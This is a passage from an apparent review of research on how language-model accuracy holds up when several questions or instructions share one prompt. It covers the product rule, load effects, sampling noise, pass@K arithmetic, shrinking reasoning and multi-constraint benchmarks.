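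Large scores give some information about the direction of the difference. Let S be the predicted loss for a pair, −(log A(1) + log A(2)), and let T be the observed loss, −log A(pair). Neither can be negative. When a model does better than predicted on a pair, T lies between 0 and S, so the difference is at most S. A model that matched or beat the product on every pair could therefore score no more than 1. Because |T − S| is never greater than T + S, a score above 2 means that the total observed loss exceeds the total predicted loss.

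Six of the eleven models scored above 1, so each must have done worse than predicted on some pairs. Only DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored above 2. For the other ten, the published score does not show whether they did better or worse than predicted overall.

Sampling noise adds to the problem, because eight attempts give only a coarse estimate of accuracy and random errors in either direction increase the sum. Zhang and colleagues do not report what a model would score if it obeyed the product rule exactly, but one can estimate it roughly. With n attempts at a true accuracy p, the logarithm of the measured accuracy has a standard error of about √((1 − p)/(np)). For n = 8, that is 0.18 for a problem at 0.8 and 0.27 for a pair at 0.64. The errors for the two problems and the pair combine to a standard error of about 0.36, which means an average absolute error of about 0.29. Dividing this by the predicted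 loss of 0.45 gives an expected deviation of about 0.65, even though the product rule holds exactly.

An exact calculation with the binomial distribution also gives about 0.65. For two problems with accuracies of 0.95, it gives about 1.15, because the noise shrinks more slowly than the predicted loss. As the accuracies approach 1, the value approaches 2. Noise alone could therefore plausibly produce scores in the range that most of the models got. These figures can't be subtracted from the table as corrections, though, because real problems vary in difficulty and the right correction would depend on the whole distribution of difficulty. Making 32 attempts at each problem and each pair would roughly halve the noise for problems with accuracies of 0.8.

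A further difficulty is that if a model fails a problem in all eight attempts, its measured accuracy is 0 and the logarithm is minus infinity. The law applies only to accuracies above zero, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they handled measured zeros. On their repository page, they describe the code release as under construction, so the code doesn't settle this either.

How the analyst handles a measured accuracy of zero matters a great deal. If both standalone accuracies in a pair are 0.5, the predicted log accuracy for the pair is −1.39. If the model never gets both answers right in eight attempts, replacing the zero with 1/16 adds 1.39 to the numerator, while replacing it with one in a million adds 12.4. Leaving the pair out adds nothing and discards one of the worst results.

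Zeros can also create a false shortfall. Suppose a model solves each of two hard problems 20% of the time and obeys the product rule, so that it solves the pair 4% of the time. The chance that it fails all eight attempts is 72% for the pair but only 17% for either problem alone. If the analyst replaces each zero with a very small number, the pairs will look much worse than the rule predicts. Even the 2.368 for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B is therefore inconclusive unless we know how the zeros entered the calculation.

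Zhang and colleagues print one case in which the direction is clear. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved a problem about assortments of cookies and a problem about a polynomial remainder in all eight standalone attempts each. With both in one prompt, it solved both in only two of eight attempts, and its reasoning was much shorter than for either problem alone. In the attempt they reproduce, the cookie answer is right, but the model makes a mistake in adding up the polynomial's terms. Dependence between errors can't explain this drop, because the model made no errors on either problem alone. The likely cause is a load effect. But they selected this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such drops are.

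Problems that a model always solves when given alone can raise its deviation but never lower it. In the same pair, both standalone accuracies are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the pair adds nothing to the denominator, but it adds 1.39 to the numerator.

The answer format might explain part of any real shortfall. The standard instruction asked the model to put "your final answer" in a single box, so a model that solved both problems might fail because it boxed only the second answer. Zhang and colleagues tried other wordings, including one that put the standalone problems in the same numbered frame as the composite prompt, and found little change. But the results they report for those checks are about the length of the reasoning, so they don't rule out an effect on accuracy.

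Comparing the average joint accuracy with the average product of the two standalone accuracies would have been simpler and avoided most of these problems. This comparison shows whether joint accuracy is above or below the product, needs no logarithms, and is barely affected by noise when there are 250 pairs. It would have required no additional runs.

### Training models to reason longer on pairs

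Zhang and colleagues then trained several models to make the length of their reasoning on a pair closer to the sum of the lengths on the two separate problems. They had DeepSeek-R1-14B write eight solutions to each problem and eight to each composite prompt. From the combinations in which all three solutions were correct, they kept the one in which the length of the composite solution was closest to the sum of the other two. They fine-tuned the models on about 3,900 solutions selected this way. They chose length as the target because an accuracy target would not specify which solution the model should imitate.

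The deviation of log accuracy also fell, from 2.368 to 0.685 for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and from 1.170 to 0.756 for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the laws for reasoning length and accuracy may reinforce each other.

A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned to finish both questions, since all of the training solutions were correct and a third of them answered two questions in one prompt. As a control, Zhang and colleagues also trained on correct solutions picked at random, without regard to length. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks was 47.6% before training, 49.3% with the control and 52.4% with matched lengths, which suggests that matching the lengths helped in general. However, they report reductions in the deviation of log accuracy relative to the untrained models rather than the control, so the share due to length is unknown.

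The drop for the 1.5B model is too large to dismiss as noise, unless it comes from the treatment of zeros. The final scores of 0.685 and 0.756 are close to what the rough calculation gives for a model that follows the product rule and solves most problems about 80% of the time. The trained models might follow the rule closely, or they might still depart from it by too little to detect in eight attempts.

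### The same pairs with many attempts

Liu and colleagues tested eight models on the 250 pairs and reported joint accuracy directly. They also reported pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. An attempt at a pair succeeds only if both answers are right.

| Model | One attempt | Largest number of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 4.0% | 28.4% (32 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 2.4% | 32.4% (128) |
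| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 13.2% | 37.2% (128) |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 2.0% | 25.2% (128) |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 38.0% (128) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.8% | 31.6% (128) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8% | 35.2% (128) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.6% | 38.4% (128) |
| Mean | 8.2% | 33.3% |

The figures for one attempt are very low. Zhang and colleagues measured DeepSeek-R1-7B at 86.8% on the same 500 problems asked one at a time, so the product rule predicts a joint accuracy of roughly 75%. Dependence between errors cannot explain a result of 2.4%. If the standalone accuracies carried over to the composite prompt, at most 26.4% of attempts would contain an error, and joint accuracy would be at least 73.6%. Taken at face value, the result shows a very large load effect.

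The comparison probably shouldn't be taken at face value, because the measurements differ in too many ways. Liu and colleagues sent the models plain text without the chat formatting they normally receive. Both answers also had to fit within 10,240 tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed that many for each problem when they measured the 86.8%. The grading program looked for sections labelled Q1 and Q2, and if it couldn't find them, it took the first two numbers it found. This could cause grading errors that wouldn't arise if each problem were answered separately.

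The answer check seems to have capped the scores. For non-numeric answers, the program ignored spaces and capitalisation but otherwise required an exact match with the reference answer, so it could reject an equivalent expression. GPT-OSS-120B was marked correct on 36.8% of pairs with eight attempts, 38.0% with 32 and 38.4% with 128. If the remaining pairs had merely been hard, the model should have solved more of them with 16 times as many attempts.

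A related experiment, in which models answered the second problem in a separate prompt, also suggests that grading errors limited the scores. GPT-OSS-120B solved 62.0% to 62.4% of the second problems whatever the number of attempts, and DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 61.2% to 61.6%. Mathematical ability is unlikely to explain why such different models scored so similarly, especially as DeepSeek-R1-7B got 86.8% elsewhere with one attempt per problem. If the grading program could recognise correct answers to only about 62% of problems, random pairing would leave about 0.62 × 0.62 = 38% of pairs solvable, which is almost exactly where GPT-OSS-120B levelled off. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the grading error rate, so this explanation remains an inference.

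Liu and colleagues credit the four DeepSeek values for single attempts to Zhang and colleagues, but the values don't appear in that paper and are difficult to reconcile with the deviations that do. If DeepSeek-R1-7B solved pairs in 2.4% of attempts, at least four fifths of the pairs would have no success in eight attempts. Given the model's accuracy on single problems, replacing each of those zero success rates with 1/16 or any smaller number would give a deviation above 1.8. The published deviation is 1.170. Either the calculation left out pairs with no successes, or the 2.4% and the 1.170 come from different runs.

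The rise from 8.2% to 33.3% also doesn't isolate the effect of extra attempts. The model could choose any word in proportion to its probability when it had a single attempt, but only the more probable words when it had several, which could have improved each attempt. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 34.8% with 8 attempts to 33.2% with 32, so the 32 could not have included the 8.

### How much the wording of a prompt can matter

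Liu and colleagues also tested whether information about the first problem affects success on the second. They had each model answer the first problem several times, kept some of those answers, and then asked it to solve the second problem in new prompts. They counted the second problem as solved if any of these attempts was correct, regardless of the result on the first.

On average, four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt contained nothing about the first problem, 57.2% when it contained the first answer, and 58.3% when it also contained the reasoning. The problems are unrelated, so the first answer does not help mathematically with the second. However, the prompt with the first answer also included the instruction to "think step by step" and a warning that the second question was a different problem. The prompt without context contained only the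 problem, between the words "Question" and "Answer". Liu and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison of whole prompts and do not attribute it to the information about the first problem.

Such changes to the wording of the standalone prompt can shift standalone accuracy by 21 percentage points, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to measure a load effect. The same composite prompt could appear to improve accuracy against a baseline of 36.2% and to harm it against a baseline of 57.2%. The instructions therefore have to be identical in both conditions, apart from whatever is needed to present a second question.

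### Why pass@K scores do not multiply

Even a perfectly run experiment with many attempts can give a misleading result if the analyst multiplies the wrong numbers. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.5 on each of two problems, with no load effect and independent errors. It gets both right in 25% of attempts at the pair. Liu and colleagues work out what happens with two attempts:

- For complete attempts at the pair, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 0.4375.
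- For each problem alone, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 0.75. The chance of solving both in separate attempts is 0.75² = 0.5625.

The difference of 0.125 is the chance that one attempt at the pair gets only the first problem right and the other gets only the second right. Each problem is then solved once, but neither attempt solves both.

In general, with accuracies a and b, Liu and colleagues prove that

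1 − (1 − ab)^K < [1 − (1 − a)^K] × [1 − (1 − b)^K]

for any K of 2 or more, as long as both accuracies are strictly between 0 and 1. When successes are rare, the left side is only about 1/K of the right. For example, with accuracies of 1% and eight attempts, the chance of solving the pair is about 0.08%, while the product of the two pass@8 scores is about 0.60%. The gap disappears again when K is so large that both sides are close to 1.

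Comparing pass@8 on pairs with the product of pass@8 scores on single problems would thus suggest that the product rule had failed, even for a model that met the rule's two conditions. The deviations in Zhang and colleagues avoid this flaw because they use the average accuracy over eight attempts. Positive dependence can hide the gap. In the example with two accuracies of 0.5, a phi coefficient of about 0.35 would raise pass@2 on the pair to 0.5625, and the scores would appear to multiply.

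A direct check would count the sets of attempts in which each problem is answered correctly at least once, but never both in the same attempt. Liu and colleagues define this statistic but do not report it for their 250 pairs.

The gap between retrying a whole task and retrying each part separately grows quickly with the number of parts. Suppose a task has ten parts, the model gets each right 80% of the time with independent errors, and someone can reliably recognise a correct answer. The model gets all ten right in 10.7% of complete attempts, so it needs 27 attempts, or 270 answers, for a 95% chance of at least one success. Trying each part four times takes 40 answers and gives a 98% chance of solving every part. With twenty parts, complete attempts require 5,180 answers, while 80 separate answers give a 97% chance. Liu and colleagues see this as the practical meaning of the accuracy law.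 If accuracy falls exponentially with length, the number of answers needed rises exponentially when every attempt starts from the beginning.

Real checks make mistakes, and Liu and colleagues calculate how much this matters when a system keeps each result that passes a check and tries again after a rejection. Let ρ be the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, R the number of attempts allowed per step, and α the highest chance that an accepted result is wrong, all measured from a point where everything so far is correct. The chance that all N steps end with correct results is then at least

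[(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)]^N

This product does not require the steps to be independent, because each factor is a conditional probability, as in the chain rule. More attempts reduce ρ^R but do not change α. In the paper's example of 100 steps, a check rejects half of all attempts, each step allows up to 12 attempts, and no more than 0.02% of accepted results are wrong, which gives a bound of about 0.957. If 1% of accepted results were wrong, the bound would be about 0.36, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to 0.37. The experiments on the 250 pairs do not test this bound, because some of the first answers were carried forward even when none had passed the check.

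## Experiments on why each answer gets worse when questions share a prompt

Unlike the two teams that tested pairs of maths problems, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, reported the accuracy of each answer inside the composite prompt. Their results, which cover eight models and eight sets of questions, therefore show the load effect directly.

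### Questions the model could already answer

For each model, Li and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all three attempts when each was asked on its own. They combined these into prompts of 3, 6, 10 or 20 questions from the same set, and used separate single-question runs as the baseline.

The fresh runs are needed because questions the model answers correctly only some of the time can also pass a three-out-of-three filter. Suppose a model always answers half the questions in a set correctly and answers each of the others correctly 70% of the time. About a third of those others pass the filter (0.7³ = 34%), so true standalone accuracy on the selected questions is 92.3%, not 100%. Using the selection runs as the baseline would therefore show a loss of 7.7 points even if sharing a prompt had no effect on accuracy.

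Compared with the fresh baseline, accuracy still fell on six of the eight sets. Claude Opus 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, lost about 7 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when each prompt contained ten of them. The small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost the most. Accuracy did not fall on OneWordQA, which tests simple facts such as capitals and chemical symbols, or on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require a few commonsense inferences.

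A 7-point loss on each answer can greatly reduce joint accuracy. If accuracy on each of ten questions drops from 0.98 to 0.91, the product drops from 0.82 to 0.39.

Length limits explain little of this, since in most sets fewer than 1% of responses reached the limit. Format errors are a bigger concern. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the grading program could not read 3.9% of responses overall and 44% for the worst combination of model and group size. Most of the unreadable responses came from R1 Qwen3 8B. The same model's accuracy on OneWordQA fell from 81.5% to 28.6% in groups of six, which Li and colleagues attribute to the answer format. Some of its losses elsewhere probably have the same cause.

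### Random groups from the full benchmark

Li and colleagues also split whole question sets into random groups of six, including questions that the models often got wrong when asked them alone. Opus 5's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond then fell by only 0.9 points from 89.5%.

The filter selects questions that the model answers reliably when they are asked alone, so accuracy on them can fall much more than it can rise when they are grouped. The full benchmark includes questions that the model often gets wrong alone, and gains on those can offset losses on the reliable ones. The filtered prompts also drew equally on each category of question, regardless of the category's share of the benchmark.

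Even so, the samples probably don't explain the whole difference. With an average accuracy of 89.5%, between 72% and 90% of the questions should pass the filter. If those questions had also lost 7 points in groups of six, the rest would have had to gain at least about 15 points to bring the overall loss down to 0.9 points. The smaller groups probably account for part of the difference.

The table gives averages over the models tested on each full set. Its last two columns show the results when the grouping accounts for which questions tend to fail.

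| Question set | Tokens per question, alone | Random groups of six: accuracy | Random groups of six: tokens | Grouped by fragility: accuracy | Grouped by fragility: tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5,802 | −10.5 points | −61% | +0.2 | −33% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1,188 | −7.5 | −68% | −0.2 | −52% |
| MATH-500 | 3,329 | −5.7 | −42% | −0.2 | −10% |
| Integrals | 2,416 | −2.5 | −61% | −0.3 | −15% |
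| GSM8K (school word problems) | 952 | −2.3 | −57% | −0.4 | −51% |
| OneWordQA | 349 | +1.9 | −63% | +1.8 | −74% |
| StrategyQA | 503 | +2.4 | −68% | +3.1 | −68% |

### How reasoning shrinks

The explanation that Li and colleagues propose is that models reason less about each question when there are more of them. They gave every question a tag, told the model to name the tag whenever it turned to that question, and counted the reasoning tokens after each tag. If T(1) is the number of tokens a question gets alone and T(k) is the number it gets in a group of k, then roughly

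T(k) / T(1) = k^m

The median value of m across models and question sets is −0.54. At that value, each question gets 55% as much reasoning in a group of three as it would alone, 38% in a group of six, 29% in a group of ten and 20% in a group of twenty. Total reasoning still grows, so ten questions together get about 2.9 times as many tokens as one. Models differ a lot. Qwen3.8 27B has a median m of only −0.15, so each question in a group of ten still gets about 71%.

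When questions share a prompt, the model shortens its reasoning by about the same proportion for questions that get long reasoning when asked alone as for those that get short reasoning, but accuracy falls more on the first kind. Li and colleagues infer that a larger share of the short reasoning is unnecessary. For example, a model might use 1,000 tokens on an easy question that needs only 200, and 10,000 on a hard one that needs 6,000. With six questions in the prompt, these would fall to 380 and 3,800, which is still enough for the easy question but not for the hard one.

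Models don't seem to be saving tokens for the other questions, because the presence of another question matters much more than the work it requires. In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) added a second question after a maths problem and measured the length of the reasoning on the first. Adding "1+1=?" shortened it by 43% in one model and 49% in another, and adding a hard problem shortened it by 49% and 46%. Adding a statement instead of a question shortened it by only 15% and 9%.

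Much of the lost reasoning is checking. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that reasoning also shortens when a long, irrelevant passage of Shakespeare precedes a single problem. For Qwen3-32B, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and the part after it by 36%. In another experiment, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the surrounding text.

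### Is shorter reasoning the whole cause?

Li and colleagues tested whether shorter reasoning alone could lower accuracy this much. They asked each question by itself again, but cut off the reasoning at the length the model had used in the group. Accuracy fell even further than in the group, and again it generally fell most on questions that normally get long reasoning. Shorter reasoning could therefore account for the entire load effect. But an abrupt cut is harsher than reasoning that the model shortens by itself, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the effect comes from shorter reasoning.

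Several other results suggest that shorter reasoning accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. On MATH-500, the fitted curve for R1 Qwen 7B is almost flat (m = −0.04), because the questions with the shortest standalone reasoning got more tokens in groups. Yet the model's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 69.8% in random groups of six questions, which a uniform reduction in reasoning can't explain.

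Training also changes how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning gets shorter. Li and colleagues compared three stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. In the first, the model learns to imitate worked solutions; in the second, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and in the third, it gets rewards for answers that a program can verify. Reasoning shrank at similar rates at all three stages, but the final model lost substantially less accuracy for a given reduction.

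Rodionov and colleagues came closer to a direct test, though they used irrelevant text instead of extra questions. They trained the first-stage OLMo model to keep its reasoning long when the prompt contained such text. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the trained model used 2,606 tokens per problem, close to the 2,869 it used without the conversation, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. Before this training, accuracy had fallen from 94.5% to 89.1%, with far shorter reasoning after the conversation. When the irrelevant text was a passage, the training reduced the loss slightly, from 3.1 to 2.3 points. If extra questions work the same way, they make reasoning both shorter and less effective.

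This load effect can be large with only two problems. On hard olympiad mathematics, five models in *Reasoning Shift* lost between 9.8 and 19.9 percentage points on average when a second problem shared the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 82.8% to 67.0%. For randomly paired problems, this drop alone would reduce the product of the two accuracies from 0.69 to 0.45.

### Grouping questions by fragility

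Li and colleagues call a question fragile for a model if the model's accuracy on it tends to drop when it shares a prompt with other questions. Within one model, the same questions tend to be fragile whatever the group size. The accuracy losses on individual questions correlate at 0.81 between different group sizes, after a correction for noise in the measured accuracies. Between different models at the same group size, the correlation is only 0.24, so fragility is mostly not a property of the question alone. Qwen3 8B and 14B, which share a training recipe, have a higher correlation than most pairs, at 0.56.

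Because of this stability, grouping questions can save tokens without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues tested each question in groups of different sizes, then put robust questions into large groups and fragile ones into small groups or alone. Averaged over the seven sets in the table, this method used 43% fewer tokens than asking every question separately, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points. The rise comes from OneWordQA and StrategyQA, where random groups already helped. Li and colleagues left out AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, because nearly every question there had to be asked alone.

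To measure fragility, Li and colleagues ran each question ten times alone and ten more times at every group size. This takes far more computation than grouping saves on questions asked only once, so they also trained a simple predictor of fragility on the text of the questions. Grouping by its predictions saved 31% of tokens on average and lost at most half a point on any set. For Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond, however, it saved almost nothing and lost 2.0 points, while grouping by measured fragility saved 24% of tokens and lost 0.4.

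This grouping would work equally well if the same questions kept failing for some other reason, so its success doesn't confirm the explanation based on reasoning length.

### When early questions take too much

Some models lose accuracy because they use too many tokens on the first few questions. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on seven benchmarks with several questions per prompt, placing every question once in each position. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81.7% to 52.5% on AIME 2024, averaged over prompts with two to five questions, but stayed at 96.2% on GSM8K with three to twelve. The small DeepSeek-R1-7B fell from 93.0% to 66.8% on MATH-500, averaged over prompts with three to nine questions. This closely matches Li and colleagues' result for the same model with questions in groups of six.

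DeepSeek-R1 often answered only the first question, while the smaller Light-R1-7B tended to repeat itself endlessly or run out of tokens. Raising the token limit made little difference. Models did better when easy questions came first, and weaker models often used much of their reasoning on the first question. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, trained to reason briefly, and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B both score 83.4% on MATH-500 when given one question at a time. With several questions per prompt, L1 scored 73.2% and the DeepSeek model 42.5%. This doesn't fit a simple explanation based on spare reasoning, since a model that already reasons briefly should have less to cut.

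Training on grouped problems helps too. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models on prompts with three problems and one shared token limit. They rewarded correct answers in the required format but did not reward brevity. As the number of problems per prompt grew, the trained models' accuracy fell more slowly than the original models' accuracy.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how models divide a limited number of reasoning tokens among competing questions. Seven models took exams with 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, and were told the points for each question and the total number of reasoning tokens available. They mostly worked through the questions in order and largely ignored the points. In exams with 20 questions, the five smaller open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. Telling them to plan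 raised this to 54%, but they did not focus the extra effort on the questions worth more points.

Their comparison with an equal split holds the total number of tokens fixed by asking each question alone with its share of the tokens. On average, the shared exam scored 2.6 points higher than the equal split with five questions, about the same with ten, and 5.0 points lower with twenty. With twenty questions, every model did worse on the shared exam. Because the total was the same, this loss must come from how the models divided the tokens, from interference between the questions, or from both.

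### When grouping helps

A load effect can also be positive. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, introduced grouped questions to save money, and reported better or comparable accuracy with the models of that time. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found little loss, and sometimes a gain, for Gemini 1.5 Pro with up to 50 questions per request. The paper suggests this is partly because the model can learn from the other images in a batch what kinds of image to expect, even without labels. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a model reviewed groups of answers together instead of one at a time, which improved performance on all six datasets, with an average relative gain of 3.87%.

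*Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for reasoning models. With 15 questions per prompt, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 used 76% fewer reasoning tokens, and their average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. When asked a single question, the models sometimes used all their tokens rechecking an answer and never gave one, which counted as an error. Grouping questions prevented some of these failures. The questions in each group came from the same dataset, so the models could also use patterns from earlier questions on later ones.

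These gains are less general than the average suggests. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's improvement comes from one dataset of scientific tables, where its score rose from 71% to 97% while o1's rose from 70% to 71%. DeepSeek-R1 also rose from 80% to 91% on GPQA, but Pan and colleagues found that it fell from 70.2% to 64.6% on GPQA-Diamond when two to five questions shared a prompt. Srivastava and colleagues used only 100 questions per dataset, and unfinished standalone runs may have lowered their baseline. Results agree better on easy questions, since Li and colleagues also found gains on StrategyQA and OneWordQA.

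### Hundreds of items in one prompt

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested prompts containing up to 2,000 items. The tasks were simple, such as counting the positive reviews in a list, and used only items that every model had classified correctly when each was presented alone. As the number of items grew, success rates fell gradually and then collapsed. No model gave the right total more than 40% of the time with 1,000 items, and all were below 20% with 2,000.

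The product rule predicts a collapse like this even without a load effect. A model that gets each item right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, gets every item right in 37% of runs with 1,000 items and 14% of runs with 2,000. Chen and colleagues report no new runs of the selected items on their own, so the real error rate could easily be as high as 0.1%. The total is also an imperfect measure of joint accuracy, because two mistakes can cancel out and a model can miscount items that it classified correctly.

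Their test of prompt length is more informative. Adding irrelevant sentences raised the average length of each item from 136 to 326 tokens but hardly changed the success rate for a given number of items. This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Shift*, where irrelevant text did harm. The results probably differ because classifying a review takes little reasoning, so a model can reason less without making more mistakes.

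### Errors within the same response

Li and colleagues graded every answer in every response, but they published the average accuracy of individual answers, not how often all the answers in one response were right. Their experiments therefore give little evidence about dependence between answers in the same response. If each of ten answers is right 91% of the time, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 10% to 91%.

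Shrinking reasoning doesn't show whether errors are positively or negatively correlated either. The power law describes averages, so it is compatible with cuts that vary from run to run, which would make errors coincide more often, and with an uneven split of a fixed amount of reasoning, which would make them coincide less often. The omitted questions in *REST* are clearer evidence of positive correlation, since a response that stops after the first answer gets all the later ones wrong.

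Grouping questions by fragility puts those with similar losses into the same prompts. This can create positive dependence in pooled results, as pairing questions of similar difficulty does.

Chen and colleagues counted the wrong items in each response in a version of their test where models listed every classification. Grok 4 Fast made mistakes in 22% of runs and averaged 117 wrong items in those runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash made mistakes in 13% of runs and averaged 5.5 wrong items in those runs. Grok's errors look strongly clustered, but these figures combine prompts with 2 to 2,000 items. If Grok failed mainly on the longest lists, its errors would be concentrated in a few runs even if they were independent within each list.

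## Experiments with several instructions on one piece of writing or code

A program can check many instructions about a piece of writing or code, such as a required number of sentences or a banned word. Researchers can therefore measure both accuracy on each instruction and joint accuracy from the same responses. They can then separate the load effect from dependence, which they cannot do with the published results on grouped questions.

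### Up to ten instructions on one text

*When Instructions Multiply* introduces two sets of tasks. ManyIFEval combines 216 writing tasks with one to ten instructions from 15 types, including keywords, length and capital letters. StyleMBPP combines 500 short Python problems with one to six instructions about coding style. The underlying tasks stay the same as the number of instructions grows, and the researchers left out combinations of conflicting instructions. They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025.

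GPT-4o followed all ten instructions in 21% of its responses according to rule-based checks, but in 66% according to its own grading.

For six of the models, the researchers measured success rates on half of the data and used them to predict joint accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average absolute error of each method.

| Method | 5 instructions, text | 10 instructions, text | 3 instructions, code | 6 instructions, code |
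| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply standalone accuracies | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Multiply accuracies in combination | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression on the number of instructions | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Both products assume independent errors and differ only in where the accuracies come from. Multiplying the accuracies measured in combination removed the large prediction errors. It would not have done so if dependence had caused them, so the main cause must be the load effect.

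The average accuracies show the direction of the prediction errors. Here they are for ten instructions on a text, with each average raised to the tenth power:

| Model | Standalone accuracy, tenth power | Accuracy in combination, tenth power | Joint accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
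| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The standalone figure is too high for every model. GPT-4o's accuracy on each instruction fell only from 0.94 to 0.85, but over ten instructions this reduces the product from 0.54 to 0.20. The calculation is rough because it ignores differences in difficulty between instructions, and because the mix of instructions can change with their number.

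Some of the published error of 0.34 is probably noise, because the half of the data used to measure rates has only about 107 prompts with a single instruction, or about seven for each type. The rates for prompts with ten instructions are measured from ten times as many checks.

### Why small errors can be weak evidence of independence

The close match between joint accuracy and the product of accuracies in combination is good evidence of independence only for models that often succeed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an average accuracy of 93%. In a beta-binomial model, a phi of 0.1 between every pair of instructions would raise its joint accuracy from 48% to about 60%. Its actual joint accuracy was 48%, so the dependence was probably weaker than that. Gemma 2 2B has an average accuracy of 55%, and the same phi would raise its joint accuracy from 0.3% to 2.2%. This is at least a sevenfold increase,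 but it adds less than two percentage points to the absolute error.

The results on code are even less informative for most models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a limit on line length in 97% of responses when that was the only instruction, but in 2% when there were five others. Neither joint accuracy nor the product can exceed the accuracy on the hardest instruction, so both lie between 0 and 2% and differ by at most two points, however the errors are related. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on line length fell from 99% to 20%. The Gemma and Llama models almost never followed the instruction about indentation, which limits their joint accuracy in the same way.

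GPT-4o is the exception. Its standalone accuracies on the six style instructions are 1, 1, 1, 0.992, 0.868 and 0.794, which multiply to 0.684, and its joint accuracy was 0.68. If the standalone accuracies carried over to the composite prompt, joint accuracy could have been between 0.65 and 0.79. GPT-4o's average accuracy also barely changed, so both conditions of the product rule seem to hold for this model on these instructions.

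*When Instructions Multiply* doesn't establish why accuracy on line length collapsed for the other two models. StyleMBPP has only six style instructions, so every prompt with six instructions contains the same six. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effect of having many instructions from the effect of one particular instruction combined with the line-length limit. One of the other instructions asks for a licence notice, and another asks for a written description of each function. Both add prose to the code, which could easily produce overlong lines.

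### What the fitted curves can and can't explain

The researchers appear to have fitted one beta-binomial distribution to prompts of every size. Such a model has the same average accuracy per instruction for two instructions as for six, so it can't represent a load effect that grows with the number of instructions. This may be why its prediction was off by 0.19 for six coding instructions.

The logistic regression assumes that each added instruction changes the log odds of complete success, log(P/(1 − P)), by a fixed amount. When P is small, the log odds are close to log P, which falls linearly with the number of instructions n if joint accuracy is p^n. So a good fit is consistent with the product rule, but the slope can equally reflect a load effect or dependence between errors.

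The regression is useful for predicting accuracy on prompts with slightly more instructions than those it was fitted to. When fitted to prompts with up to nine instructions, it predicted joint accuracy on ten instructions with an average error of 0.03. The error was 0.15 when it was fitted only to prompts with up to five.

### Up to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ran a larger experiment called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. It combines one to twelve instructions, or constraints, of 36 types, ranging from avoiding a word to making the first letters of the sentences spell a given word. Programs checked the responses of 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus.

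The load effect was large. With k constraints in a prompt, average accuracy on each was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

The formula gives an accuracy of 72% with one constraint, 41% with eight and 29% with twelve. Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted average accuracy on prompts with nine to twelve with a mean error of 0.2 percentage points. The formula looks like the product rule, but it gives the accuracy on a single constraint, which would stay at 72% if there were no load effect.

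How much accuracy fell as constraints were added differed greatly between models and constraints. GPT-5.5's average accuracy fell from 98.4% with one constraint to 53.0% with twelve. Across all models, accuracy at avoiding a given word was 98% when it was the only constraint and 90% over prompts with any number of constraints. For writing an exact number of paragraphs, the figures were 100% and 40%. Constraints on the overall structure of a text lost accuracy about twice as fast as constraints on its words and letters.

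### Are the failures nearly independent?

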